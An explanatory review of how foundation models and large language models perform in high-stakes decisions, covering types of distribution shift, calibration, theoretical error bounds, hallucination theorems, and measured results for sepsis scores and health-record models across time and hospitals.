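# Foundation models and large language models in high-stakes decisions: reliability and behaviour under distribution shift

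## General-purpose models, consequential decisions and distribution shift

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data, which its developer or others then adapt, or simply instruct, to do many tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that takes in and produces text, sometimes along with images or other inputs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. People now use these models in high-stakes decisions, meaning decisions whose errors can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or safety. Developers built few of the models for any one such decision, and the cases that arise in use may differ from those in training and testing. For each new use, it is therefore an open question how far evidence of good performance in another setting applies.

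### From pretraining to prompt

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), in which Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a common base for others to build on. In the pretraining stage, the developer hides part of a text and adjusts the model until it predicts the hidden part well. The early language model BERT learned by filling gaps in sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts", while the GPT models learned by predicting the next word. Because the hidden text is itself the correct answer, nobody has to label the data by hand, and the training set can be very large.

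Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version for chat models, in which the developer trains the model on good example answers, fits a second model to predict which outputs people prefer, and then adjusts the first model until its outputs score well with the second.

Prompting adapts a model to a task without changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could take on new tasks this way, while GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, showed only traces of the ability. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had trained for this ability or expected it. With prompting, users now often do the last step of building a model themselves. Xian, Baker and colleagues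 (2025) observe in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that this blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it.

Unlike general-purpose models, some predictors are built for one task. Many American hospitals, for example, use a commercial score that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained version 2 of the score on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters from early 2023, using a fixed list of inputs, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory values and vital signs, and one definition of the outcome. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) then ran this version, unchanged, on 198,494 later encounters without showing clinicians the scores. It produced a score from 0 to 100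 every fifteen minutes. With the alarm threshold set at 9, it flagged 82.4% of the encounters with sepsis, and 11.4% of its alarms were correct.

The score produced many false alarms, but the figures have a clear meaning because they describe one version of it, in one hospital group, under one definition of sepsis. Even so, the chance that the score ranked an encounter with sepsis above one without it ranged from 85% to 94%, depending on which of three official definitions the researchers applied. No one can give comparable figures for an LLM until the task, the prompt wording and the model version are fixed.

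### Four routes from output to decision

A model's output can enter a decision as advice to a lay person or to a professional, as a score or ranking, or as an action the system takes itself. How it enters the decision determines who can catch a mistake.

Many lay people already ask chatbots for advice. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. In KFF's US poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Someone who asks because they do not know the answer is less able to notice a wrong one, and may also have left an important detail out of the question.

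A doctor, lawyer or recruiter who asks a model for a draft or a second opinion can, in principle, check it against their own training. The American Medical Association found that 66% of physicians used AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it is only an upper limit on LLM use. A model can also influence a decision without giving explicit advice. Xian and colleagues note that a model's summary of a record may sway a diagnosis just by stressing one condition over another.

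The sepsis number is one example of a score, and an LLM's ranking of job applications for an employer is another. Somebody must then choose a cut-off, and a human may never review the case of a person who falls on the wrong side of it.

Utah has gone furthest towards letting an AI system act. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions, but not to issue new ones, handle controlled drugs or change a treatment plan. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a later pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne under a physician's review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In the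 Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state grants the company twelve months of relief from certain rules and expressly withholds any endorsement.

In practice, the routes overlap. If a physician approves every suggestion from a model without reading it, the model is in effect making the decisions, even if it is officially described as advisory.

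### What distribution shift is

Distribution shift is any difference between P, the distribution of a model's training data, and Q, the distribution of the data it receives in use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses P for the prompts a model was trained on and Q for the prompts users send after its release. When the concern is a test rather than training, P is the distribution of the test data. A case is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training or test data.

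A foundation model has more than one distribution that could count as the training distribution P. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a model that predicts poverty from satellite images. A developer pretrains it on images of the whole world, fine-tunes it on labelled examples from Nigeria and then applies it in Malawi. Images from Malawi are out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning data but not for the pretraining data.

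Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of distribution shift by which part of the relation between the input x and the correct answer y changes and which part stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same (P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y|x) = Q(y|x)). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the contrast and brightness differ from those in the training images.

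The base rate, or the share of cases that have the condition in question, may change. Medical papers call this share prevalence. In this kind of shift, usually called label shift, P(y) ≠ Q(y) while P(x|y) = Q(x|y). For example, flu causes the same cough in January as in July, but a far larger share of people who cough in January have flu.

A change in the base rate can make a model's alarms less reliable even if its error rates don't change. Suppose a model flags a share s of true cases and a share f of the others, and the base rate is b. The share of its alarms that are correct is then s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)). Dutta and colleagues measured s at 82.4% and f at 19.3%, with sepsis in 2.9% of encounters, which gives the 11.4% above. With the same s and f, about 32% of alarms would be correct in a ward where 10% of patients had sepsis, and about 4% in a clinic where 1% had it.

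Finally, the relation between the input and the right answer may change, so that P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x) even where the inputs look the same. This is called concept shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the everyday example of a word that used to signal displeasure and becomes slang for approval. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a more serious case, in which a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine would badly overestimate the risk for patients after one was introduced.

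The type of shift matters in practice because the remedies differ. When the base rate changes, a hospital that knows the new rate can adjust its alarm threshold. When inputs are unfamiliar, more varied training data may help. After a concept shift, the old data contain the wrong answers, so adding more of the same data will not help.

Real distribution shifts usually combine several types of change. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the same sepsis product at four American health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned it on local records. The base rate of sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alarm threshold at 14 and another at 37, and the share of correct alarms ranged from 13% to 26%. Base rates only partly explain that range. The University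 of Michigan had the lowest share of correct alarms with a base rate of 5.9%, while MetroHealth in Cleveland had a higher share with a base rate of 2.2%, because far fewer of its patients without sepsis reached the threshold.

### Calibration and trust

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A tool can rank cases well without being calibrated. Dutta and colleagues warn that a sepsis score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Calibration also depends on the distribution of cases. A tool that correctly puts the chance of flu at 30% for certain symptoms in January will overstate it in July.

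A system's trustworthiness is distinct from the trust people place in it. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) treats trustworthiness as a property of the system that justifies relying on it. Trust is the user's willingness to rely on the system when something is at stake, and it shows in what the user does with the output. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds a test: trust is warranted if it would change when the system's trustworthiness changed. A user who would trust the system just as much if it got worse therefore has unwarranted trust, even if the system is good. People misuse a system when their trust exceeds its trustworthiness, and they neglect a tool that would have helped them when their trust falls short of it.

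Satisfaction surveys measure users' trust. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health said they find the information helpful. This would be evidence that the chatbots are trustworthy only if those users could tell a sound answer from an equally well-written unsound one.

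### Why general-purpose models are a distinct case

Five features separate these models from a tool like the sepsis score.

A general-purpose model has no single intended use to validate it against. Yang and colleagues define reliability as the capacity to perform intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, but this definition can't be applied until someone specifies the intended function. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even a full list of present and planned uses would not cover every use.

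Outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data. Without that access, a hospital or court has no direct way to tell how much its own cases differ from the data, and it cannot rule out that the data included the questions in a published test.

Language models take free-form input and produce free-form output. Small changes to a prompt can affect performance considerably. For example, GPT-3 became much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers. Many real questions also have several reasonable answers, so there may be no single right answer to mark the output against.

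If a thousand clinics or employers rely on the same model, a flaw in it may show up in all of them at once, whereas the mistakes of a thousand separate people would partly cancel out.

The version in use may differ from the version tested. Dutta and colleagues could keep their sepsis score unchanged throughout the study, whereas OpenAI names two successive models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as the source of health answers in a single product. GPT-5.6 did better on OpenAI's benchmark, but a clinic's test of GPT-5.5 would not automatically apply to it.

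These are partly differences of degree. The sepsis score is proprietary too, and its vendor has replaced it once. Broad pretraining can also make a model more robust on unfamiliar data, and whoever deploys an LLM can reduce the differences by limiting it to a narrower task. Xian and colleagues propose a written specification for each use and sketch one for a pharmacy chatbot. The chatbot should handle up to twelve turns of conversation, typing errors, missing patient details and drugs that do not exist, and should refuse requests for prescription medicines. Current practice falls well short of this. Of the more than 50 biomedical foundation models they examined, about 31% had no robustness assessment, and only about 10% had been evaluated on data from an outside site.

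### Kinds of evidence

Developers of clinical AI usually validate a model on held-out records from the same source, later records from the same health system, or records from another institution. *Validation is not enough* accepts that all three methods are sound when conditions resemble those of the test, but argues that routine care rarely preserves those conditions. Claims about LLMs in high-stakes decisions therefore need several other kinds of evidence. The best of this evidence comes from medicine, partly because hospitals record outcomes and medical researchers often run trials. There is less from hiring, law and navigation.

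| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theory | Under what assumptions does good performance on P carry over to Q? |
| Measured shifts | How much does performance fall when the time, place or users change? |
| Tests on vignettes (short written cases) | Does the answer stay right after a change that should not matter? |
| Reanalysis of a disputed result | Did a reported failure come from the model or from the way of testing it? |
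| Experiments on confidence scores | Does low confidence give warning of an error? |
| Comparisons of many models | Do different models fail on the same cases and the same people? |
| Randomised experiments with users | Do people decide better with the model's advice than without it? |
| Trials in working clinics | Does the tool change care or its results under ordinary conditions? |
| Incident records | What has gone wrong in use, even if nobody knows how often? |

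## What theory says about models outside their training data

Learning theory puts an upper limit on how much worse a model can do when it moves from one distribution to another. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved the standard version of this limit for rules that sort cases into two classes. Their example is a spam filter that a developer trains on one group's email and then gives to a new user. The limit depends on three quantities, and outsiders cannot work out any of them for most commercial LLMs.

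### The domain-adaptation bound

Write ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) for the error rates of a rule h on the training distribution P and on the distribution in use, Q. Leaving aside a correction for finite samples, the bound is:

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½·d(P, Q) + λ

The error on P is the ordinary test result.

The distance d(P, Q) counts only differences between P and Q that matter to the rules the model could have learned. Any two such rules disagree at some rate on P and at some rate on Q, and the distance is twice the largest gap between those rates over all pairs of rules. Researchers can approximate it without labels by pooling cases from P and Q and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier barely beats guessing, the distance is small.

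The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, adding the error on P to the error on Q, that any single rule can achieve. It is large after a concept shift. Suppose P and Q contain the same inputs in the same proportions, but the right answer has flipped for 10% of them. Any rule then gets each of those inputs wrong on either P or Q, so λ is at least 0.10.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule. The error rate of h on Q is at most the joint rule's error rate on Q plus the rate at which the two rules disagree there. Their disagreement rate is at most ½·d(P, Q) higher on Q than on P, and on P it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

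When a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders cannot estimate any of the terms, because each requires cases from P. The error on P requires labelled cases from P, and the distance requires unlabelled cases from both distributions. λ requires labelled cases from both, and a search through every rule the model could represent. *Multi-Source to Multi-Target Decentralized Federated Domain Adaptation* (2023) treats that search as impractical even for cooperating organisations if they cannot pool their data.

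A hospital could instead use a public benchmark as P and estimate the first two terms from that. It would still need λ, which usually takes at least some labelled cases from Q to estimate, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). But a hospital with enough labelled cases of its own can measure the model's error on them directly and does not need the bound.

### When the error rate stays the same

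The bound covers total error, which lumps missed cases together with false alarms. Consider a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people who have a condition) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who don't). Here is what happens when a clinic applies it to 1,000 people at two different base rates:

| | Half have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 450 | 18 |
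| True cases missed | 50 | 2 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Total error | 10% | 10% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 15.5% |

The total error is the same in both columns, so the clinic could not tell from any limit on total error that most of its alarms are now false. In the second group, a rule that never raised an alarm would be wrong only 2% of the time, which is a lower total error than the test's. The test finds 18 cases but raises 98 false alarms, so it is still worth using if a missed case is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

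A general-purpose chatbot may receive the same description of symptoms from an emergency physician and from a worried person at home. The base rates of disease are very different in the two cases, and the text may not show which applies.

### The case for broad pretraining

Bommasani and colleagues consider foundation models a particularly promising route to robustness, because many older remedies work only for a narrow type of shift. They report a hypothesis that pretraining makes the model's representations of data from different sources more similar. In their satellite example, a model pretrained on images of both Nigeria and Malawi may represent roofs and roads in the same way for both countries. A rule fitted to Nigerian labels would then receive similar inputs from Malawi. Pretraining would thus have reduced the distance in the bound.

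Their best-known evidence comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text. It matched a standard network at 76% accuracy on ordinary photographs and beat it by 35 percentage points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. They also concede that such results were largely empirical and that the mechanism was poorly understood.

They expected much less help with spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the answer in training but not in use. Examples include surgical markings in medical images and grass in photographs of cows. The rules "there is grass" and "there is a cow" give the same answer on nearly all the training photographs but different answers for a cow on a beach. This pair of rules makes the distance large, even though there is a rule that works everywhere.

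Diverse pretraining data can break a spurious correlation if they include enough counterexamples. If the pretraining data contain the same correlation, as web text does with demographic stereotypes, pretraining can make the problem worse. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a larger model alone does not solve it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) raises the concern that the large number of parameters may strengthen spurious correlations, though it also proposes using foundation models to detect them.

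Change over time is a different problem. A model whose training data end in March cannot have learned about a drug recall in June, however broad the data were. The old and new answers conflict, so λ is large. A search tool can help by adding the current text to the prompt, which changes the input, but only if it finds the right page.

Adapting a pretrained model can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. Bommasani and colleagues cite image experiments in which training only the final layer of a pretrained model gave better out-of-distribution results than fine-tuning all of it, apparently because full fine-tuning distorted what the model had already learned. So a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records can't assume that the model will still perform as well on patients from elsewhere. However, further pretraining on specialised text or satellite images improved results considerably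 in those fields.

### Falsehoods without any shift

Even if Q matched P exactly, some language models would still produce falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often they do so about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

Some true facts of this kind will be missing from any training set. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the probability that the next fact will be new from the share of facts in the data that appear exactly once. If half of the posts about lunch in the training set report something that appears nowhere else, about half of future posts about lunch will report something new.

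Suppose the model is calibrated. For a text generator this means, roughly, that statements it produces with a given probability turn up in real text about that often. About half of its statements about lunch must then be absent from its training data. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that half will be false.

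In the simplest version of the theorem, with at least 99% probability over the draw of the training data:

falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala assume that the world does not change, that documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one such fact and no errors, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. They also leave out prompts, and expect falsehoods to be more common when prompts come from a different distribution than the training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that "fact" has a narrow meaning in this framework. Under its definition, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

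The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training data or that follow rules, as arithmetic does. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases. They argue that references to articles and books usually appear in many places, so invented references are not statistically unavoidable. The same reasoning would apply to well-known court cases. Models may invent references and cases for another reason, such as a limited capacity to store their training data.

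Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". Their central idea is that producing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one. They turn the language model into a classifier, which accepts a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then test this classifier on an equal mix of valid responses and random errors, and prove that:

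model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − (most valid responses to any prompt / fewest wrong responses to any prompt) − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It tends to be small after pretraining, because otherwise the developer could lower the training loss by rescaling the model's probabilities.

For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, and nothing about a stranger reveals which is correct. Suppose 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the version of the theorem for arbitrary facts implies an error rate of at least 19%. With a million examples, the correction for sample size is much larger, and the minimum falls to about 8%.

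Neither result makes falsehoods inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". The theorem allows this because the system is not calibrated in the required sense, as its output looks nothing like the text a base model learns to imitate. Training after pretraining can make a chatbot somewhat more like this system.

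### Exam grading and abstention

Chatbots still guess after that further training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

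Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then scores an average of p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points by answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm varies with the application and the user. A clinic choosing a model for one task could set such a penalty itself.

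The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), still argues that one-off details produce unavoidable errors in pretraining and that grading by accuracy then rewards guessing.

Abstaining reduces errors only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right on the cases it receives. Some methods for deciding when to pass a case to a person have statistical guarantees, but these generally assume that new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. Abstaining can also leave users to decide without help, as when someone asks at night whether chest pain can wait until morning.

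### The prompt and the scoring rule belong to the test

Kalai and colleagues treat a case as a pair of a prompt and a response, and the error rate as an average over a distribution of prompts. The prompt includes everything in the text, including the facts, their order, the answer options and any instruction to reply with a single letter. A test made of tidy summaries with four options therefore has a different distribution from messages that patients type on their phones, even if the medical facts are identical. If the right answer stays the same, this is a covariate shift. *Mind the instructions* (2023) tested whether prompted models react to factors that should make no difference.

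The scoring rule determines which responses count as errors. If someone was born on 30 September, "sometime in autumn" is a true answer to when they were born, but it scores zero if the answer key requires a date. Examiners must also decide whether to accept a request for more information. A model forced to choose among fixed options can neither abstain nor ask. The same model can therefore have quite different error rates on the same cases, depending on the scoring rule and response format. Researchers have disagreed over how far this explains some reported failures in emergency triage.

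Kalai and colleagues do not analyse errors that nobody could detect from the prompt and response alone. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. In a medical question, the missing detail might be a pregnancy, and an answer that is correct for the question as written could still harm the person who asked it.

### Can a general-purpose model be certified?

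Some researchers conclude that general-purpose models are unfit for safety-critical work, where a failure in operation would harm people or the environment. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) argues that such work requires a guarantee that outputs will be accurate enough for the intended use and that the same input will always produce the same output. In Carchidi's view, LLMs guarantee neither, and higher benchmark scores have not brought them closer to doing so.

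Carchidi cites a US National Academies report that describes the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% safety as "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The lower figure allows one failure in 20 cases and the higher figure one in ten billion. Testing cannot confirm the higher figure, because showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in ten billion would require about 30 billion independent cases with no failures, all drawn from the conditions of use. Each new version of the model would need the same number of new tests.

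Carchidi compares OpenAI's o1-preview with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that follows explicit rules, to show how a score differs from a guarantee. On puzzles about stacking blocks, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard problems but only 23.63% of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward solved all of them. The scores date from 2024 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the planner's method guarantees that its answers are correct, and a high score on a sample of problems can't guarantee that for a model.

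*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which deals with software that controls physical equipment, finds that current safety standards do not fully fit foundation models and that the models' lack of transparency makes them hard to audit. It proposes new testing methods, and recertification as a model changes.

One reply is that the theory is too pessimistic to support a verdict against the models. Ben-David and colleagues replaced an earlier measure of distance because it "unnecessarily inflates the bound". Even their improved version includes a correction for finite samples that grows with the model's flexibility. For a class of rules with a complexity (VC dimension) of one million, estimated from a million cases from each distribution, the correction alone is more than 20, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation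 to Emergence* that a bound can be valid but numerically loose, and that a robustness guarantee may assume a model of attack that natural shifts do not follow.

This reply is correct that a bound above 100% is no evidence that a model will fail, but it is not evidence of safety either. Carchidi's argument rests mainly on the lack of a guarantee, which a loose bound cannot provide.

The stronger reply is that safety is a property of the whole system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes an AI model from the AI system built on it. A system can restrict the questions it accepts, check outputs against a database and pass doubtful cases to a person. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) recommends judging both the model and the application, partly because the range of inputs and the context of use are hard to define for the model alone. With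 a narrow application, testers have a definite input distribution Q to sample from.

Carchidi accepts part of this. The paper treats reliability as a matter of combining human and machine judgment well, and proposes a hybrid of machine learning and explicit rules as the remedy. Carchidi criticises developers for leaving most of the work of making the models safe to the organisations that use them.

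How much reliability the rest of the system adds depends on whether its checks fail independently. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer misses 5% of its errors, 0.25% of cases end in an uncorrected error. A reviewer with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, might miss half of the errors, which would raise the figure to 2.5%. Reaching a failure rate of one in ten billion would take eight fully independent layers that each fail once in 20 cases. Few decisions about health, jobs or law meet that standard today, with or without AI, so for those decisions it is more useful to compare the system's error rate with that of the people who make them now.

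## Measured performance when the time, place or users change

Outsiders can rarely calculate a theoretical limit for a real model, so most knowledge about distribution shift comes from measurement. Researchers test a model on cases from a later year, another hospital or a new group of users, and compare the results with its usual scores. The comparison is most informative when they also test a simpler model, built for that one task, under the same shift.

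### Early results on text and images

The early measurements date from 2020 to 2022 and cover old models, but later studies still use the methods. In the 2020 paper *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues compared BERT and similar language models with older text classifiers. They trained each model on one kind of text, such as reviews of American restaurants, and tested it on another, such as reviews of Japanese restaurants. The pretrained models usually lost much less accuracy than the older classifiers. Larger versions were not consistently more robust, but more varied pretraining data helped.

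Accuracy on shifted data is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that does better on the ordinary test usually does better on the shifted one too. Taori, Dave and colleagues dealt with this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, also from 2020. They tested 204 image classifiers and found that models trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell close to a single curve, β, which predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above that curve:

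effective robustness(f) = shifted accuracy(f) − β(ordinary accuracy(f))

Suppose classifiers with 76% accuracy on photographs typically get 25% of sketches right. A model with 76% on photographs and 60% on sketches then has an effective robustness of 35 percentage points. A model whose accuracy on sketches rises only as much as its improvement on photographs predicts has none. Taori and colleagues found that most techniques meant to make classifiers robust gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, but training on much more data gave some.

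The measure depends on having a curve to compare with. Teney and colleagues reported in 2023 that on some real datasets, models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution.

CLIP was the striking exception to the curve. It scored 35 points higher than the standard network on sketches, and almost all of that lead is effective robustness because the two models had the same accuracy on photographs. Researchers then disagreed about the cause. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned web images, including many drawings, so sketches may not be out-of-distribution for it as they are for a classifier that has seen only photographs.

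In 2022, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues separately tested several possible causes of CLIP's gain in robustness, including the use of captions and the size of the training set, and concluded that the main cause was the variety of the training images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues then retrained CLIP without the training images that most resembled the test images. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images could not explain most of the gain. In a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, the same group removed whole styles of image. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings. Shi, Carlini and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrank when the researchers predicted accuracy under shift from several in-distribution tests rather than from ImageNet alone.

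Together, these results suggest that CLIP handles unfamiliar examples of styles in its training data well, but handles styles missing from that data much less well. A public robustness score is therefore hard to use without knowing what the model was trained on.

Adapting the model can reduce the advantage. When OpenAI fitted a new final layer to CLIP on ImageNet, accuracy there rose by about 9 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Full fine-tuning can cause a larger drop. Across ten datasets, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found in 2022 that it gave about 2% higher accuracy in-distribution than training the final layer alone, but 7% lower accuracy out-of-distribution. The final layer starts out random, and while it is still wrong, training changes the model's internal features for the training inputs more than it changes those for other inputs. Training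 the final layer first and then the whole model gave better results on both kinds of data. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models also helps.

### Later years and other hospitals

Health-record foundation models give more direct evidence about high-stakes decisions. These models learn to predict the next codes in a patient's history (diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results), much as a language model predicts the next word. A small classifier then uses the model's summary of a patient to estimate the risk of one outcome. Most studies report the AUROC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

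The main comparison of performance over time is still an early one, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023). Guo, Steinberg and colleagues trained classifiers on Stanford admissions from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on admissions up to 2021. The task-specific baseline was a logistic regression on counts of codes. In predicting long hospital stays, the baseline's AUROC fell by 4.5% on average in later years, against 1.3% for the pretrained model. In predicting admission to intensive care, it had fallen by 8.0% for the baseline and 3.3% for the pretrained model by 2017–2021. In predicting readmission within 30 days, the pretrained model's AUROC fell more than the baseline's, by 7.3% against 4.4%. Calibration results were mixed, and the pretrained model was sometimes worse.

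Moving a model to another hospital can reduce its performance far more. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model on admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They then applied it to admissions in Chicago from March 2020 to March 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The table gives the AUROC for four outcomes, predicted from the first 24 hours of each stay.

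| Outcome | Boston, classifier on the frozen model | Chicago, same classifier | Chicago, after fine-tuning on Boston records | Chicago, after further fine-tuning on local records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Later intensive care | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Later mechanical ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

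Without adaptation, the model predicted transfers to intensive care barely better than chance, but it predicted death almost as well as it had in Boston. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that death is a distinct and well-documented event, while a transfer also depends on free beds, local policy and pandemic triage rules, which the record may not show. If so, much of the drop came from concept shift, since the same patient could go to intensive care in one hospital and stay on the ward in the other.

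Fine-tuning the whole model on Boston records improved all four results in Chicago, so the damage that Kumar and colleagues saw in image models does not always occur. Further fine-tuning on about 7,000 local admissions recovered most of the loss for intensive care and ventilation. It made the predictions of death and long stays slightly worse, possibly because those patients had first come in during the opening five weeks of the pandemic. The study has no task-specific baseline, so it does not show whether a simpler model would have lost as much. The hospital, the period and how staff documented care all changed at once, so the results do not show how much each affected performance.

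A model does much better if the new hospital trains the classifier on its own patients. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, tested a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients at a children's hospital in Toronto and a hospital in Boston. At each site they trained classifiers for eight outcomes on local records and compared them with gradient boosting, a strong conventional method, trained on the same records. The Stanford model had a mean AUROC of 0.880 in Toronto, against 0.855 for gradient boosting, and 0.828 in Boston, against 0.807. Neither difference was statistically significant. After further pretraining on local records, the model reached 0.901 in Toronto and 0.848 in Boston, both significant gains.

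Local training did better on one outcome, long hospital stays, which the averages don't show. In Toronto, the conventional model scored 0.866 on this outcome, the Stanford model 0.815, and the Stanford model with extra local pretraining 0.839. The order was the same in Boston. Length of stay depends on how a hospital organises care as well as on the patient's illness. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, which uses a US-trained model to predict length of stay at an Italian hospital, notes that such a model reflects the diseases, guidelines and treatment pathways of the place its data came from.

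The main practical gain was a reduced need for labelled data. With extra local pretraining, the Stanford model needed only 128 labelled examples per task to match, on average, a conventional model trained on all the available labelled examples. The source of the pretraining data also mattered. The Stanford model beat a Boston-pretrained model when tested in Toronto and a Toronto-pretrained model when tested in Boston.

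More recent work has tried to avoid local training. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on records from New York University's hospitals and applied it unchanged to Stanford patients. They report that its predictions generalized to these patients, even though some codes had no exact equivalent at Stanford and some inputs were missing.

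On New York patients, with no change of hospital, the same model roughly matched models fine-tuned for each disease. In predicting onset within two years, its mean AUROC was 0.780, against 0.767 for the fine-tuned models. MedGemma, a medical LLM from Google that received each history as text in a prompt, averaged 0.659. Gao and colleagues also warn that many evaluations are flawed because chronic diagnoses recur at visit after visit, so a model can score well by repeating earlier diagnoses while failing to predict new disease.

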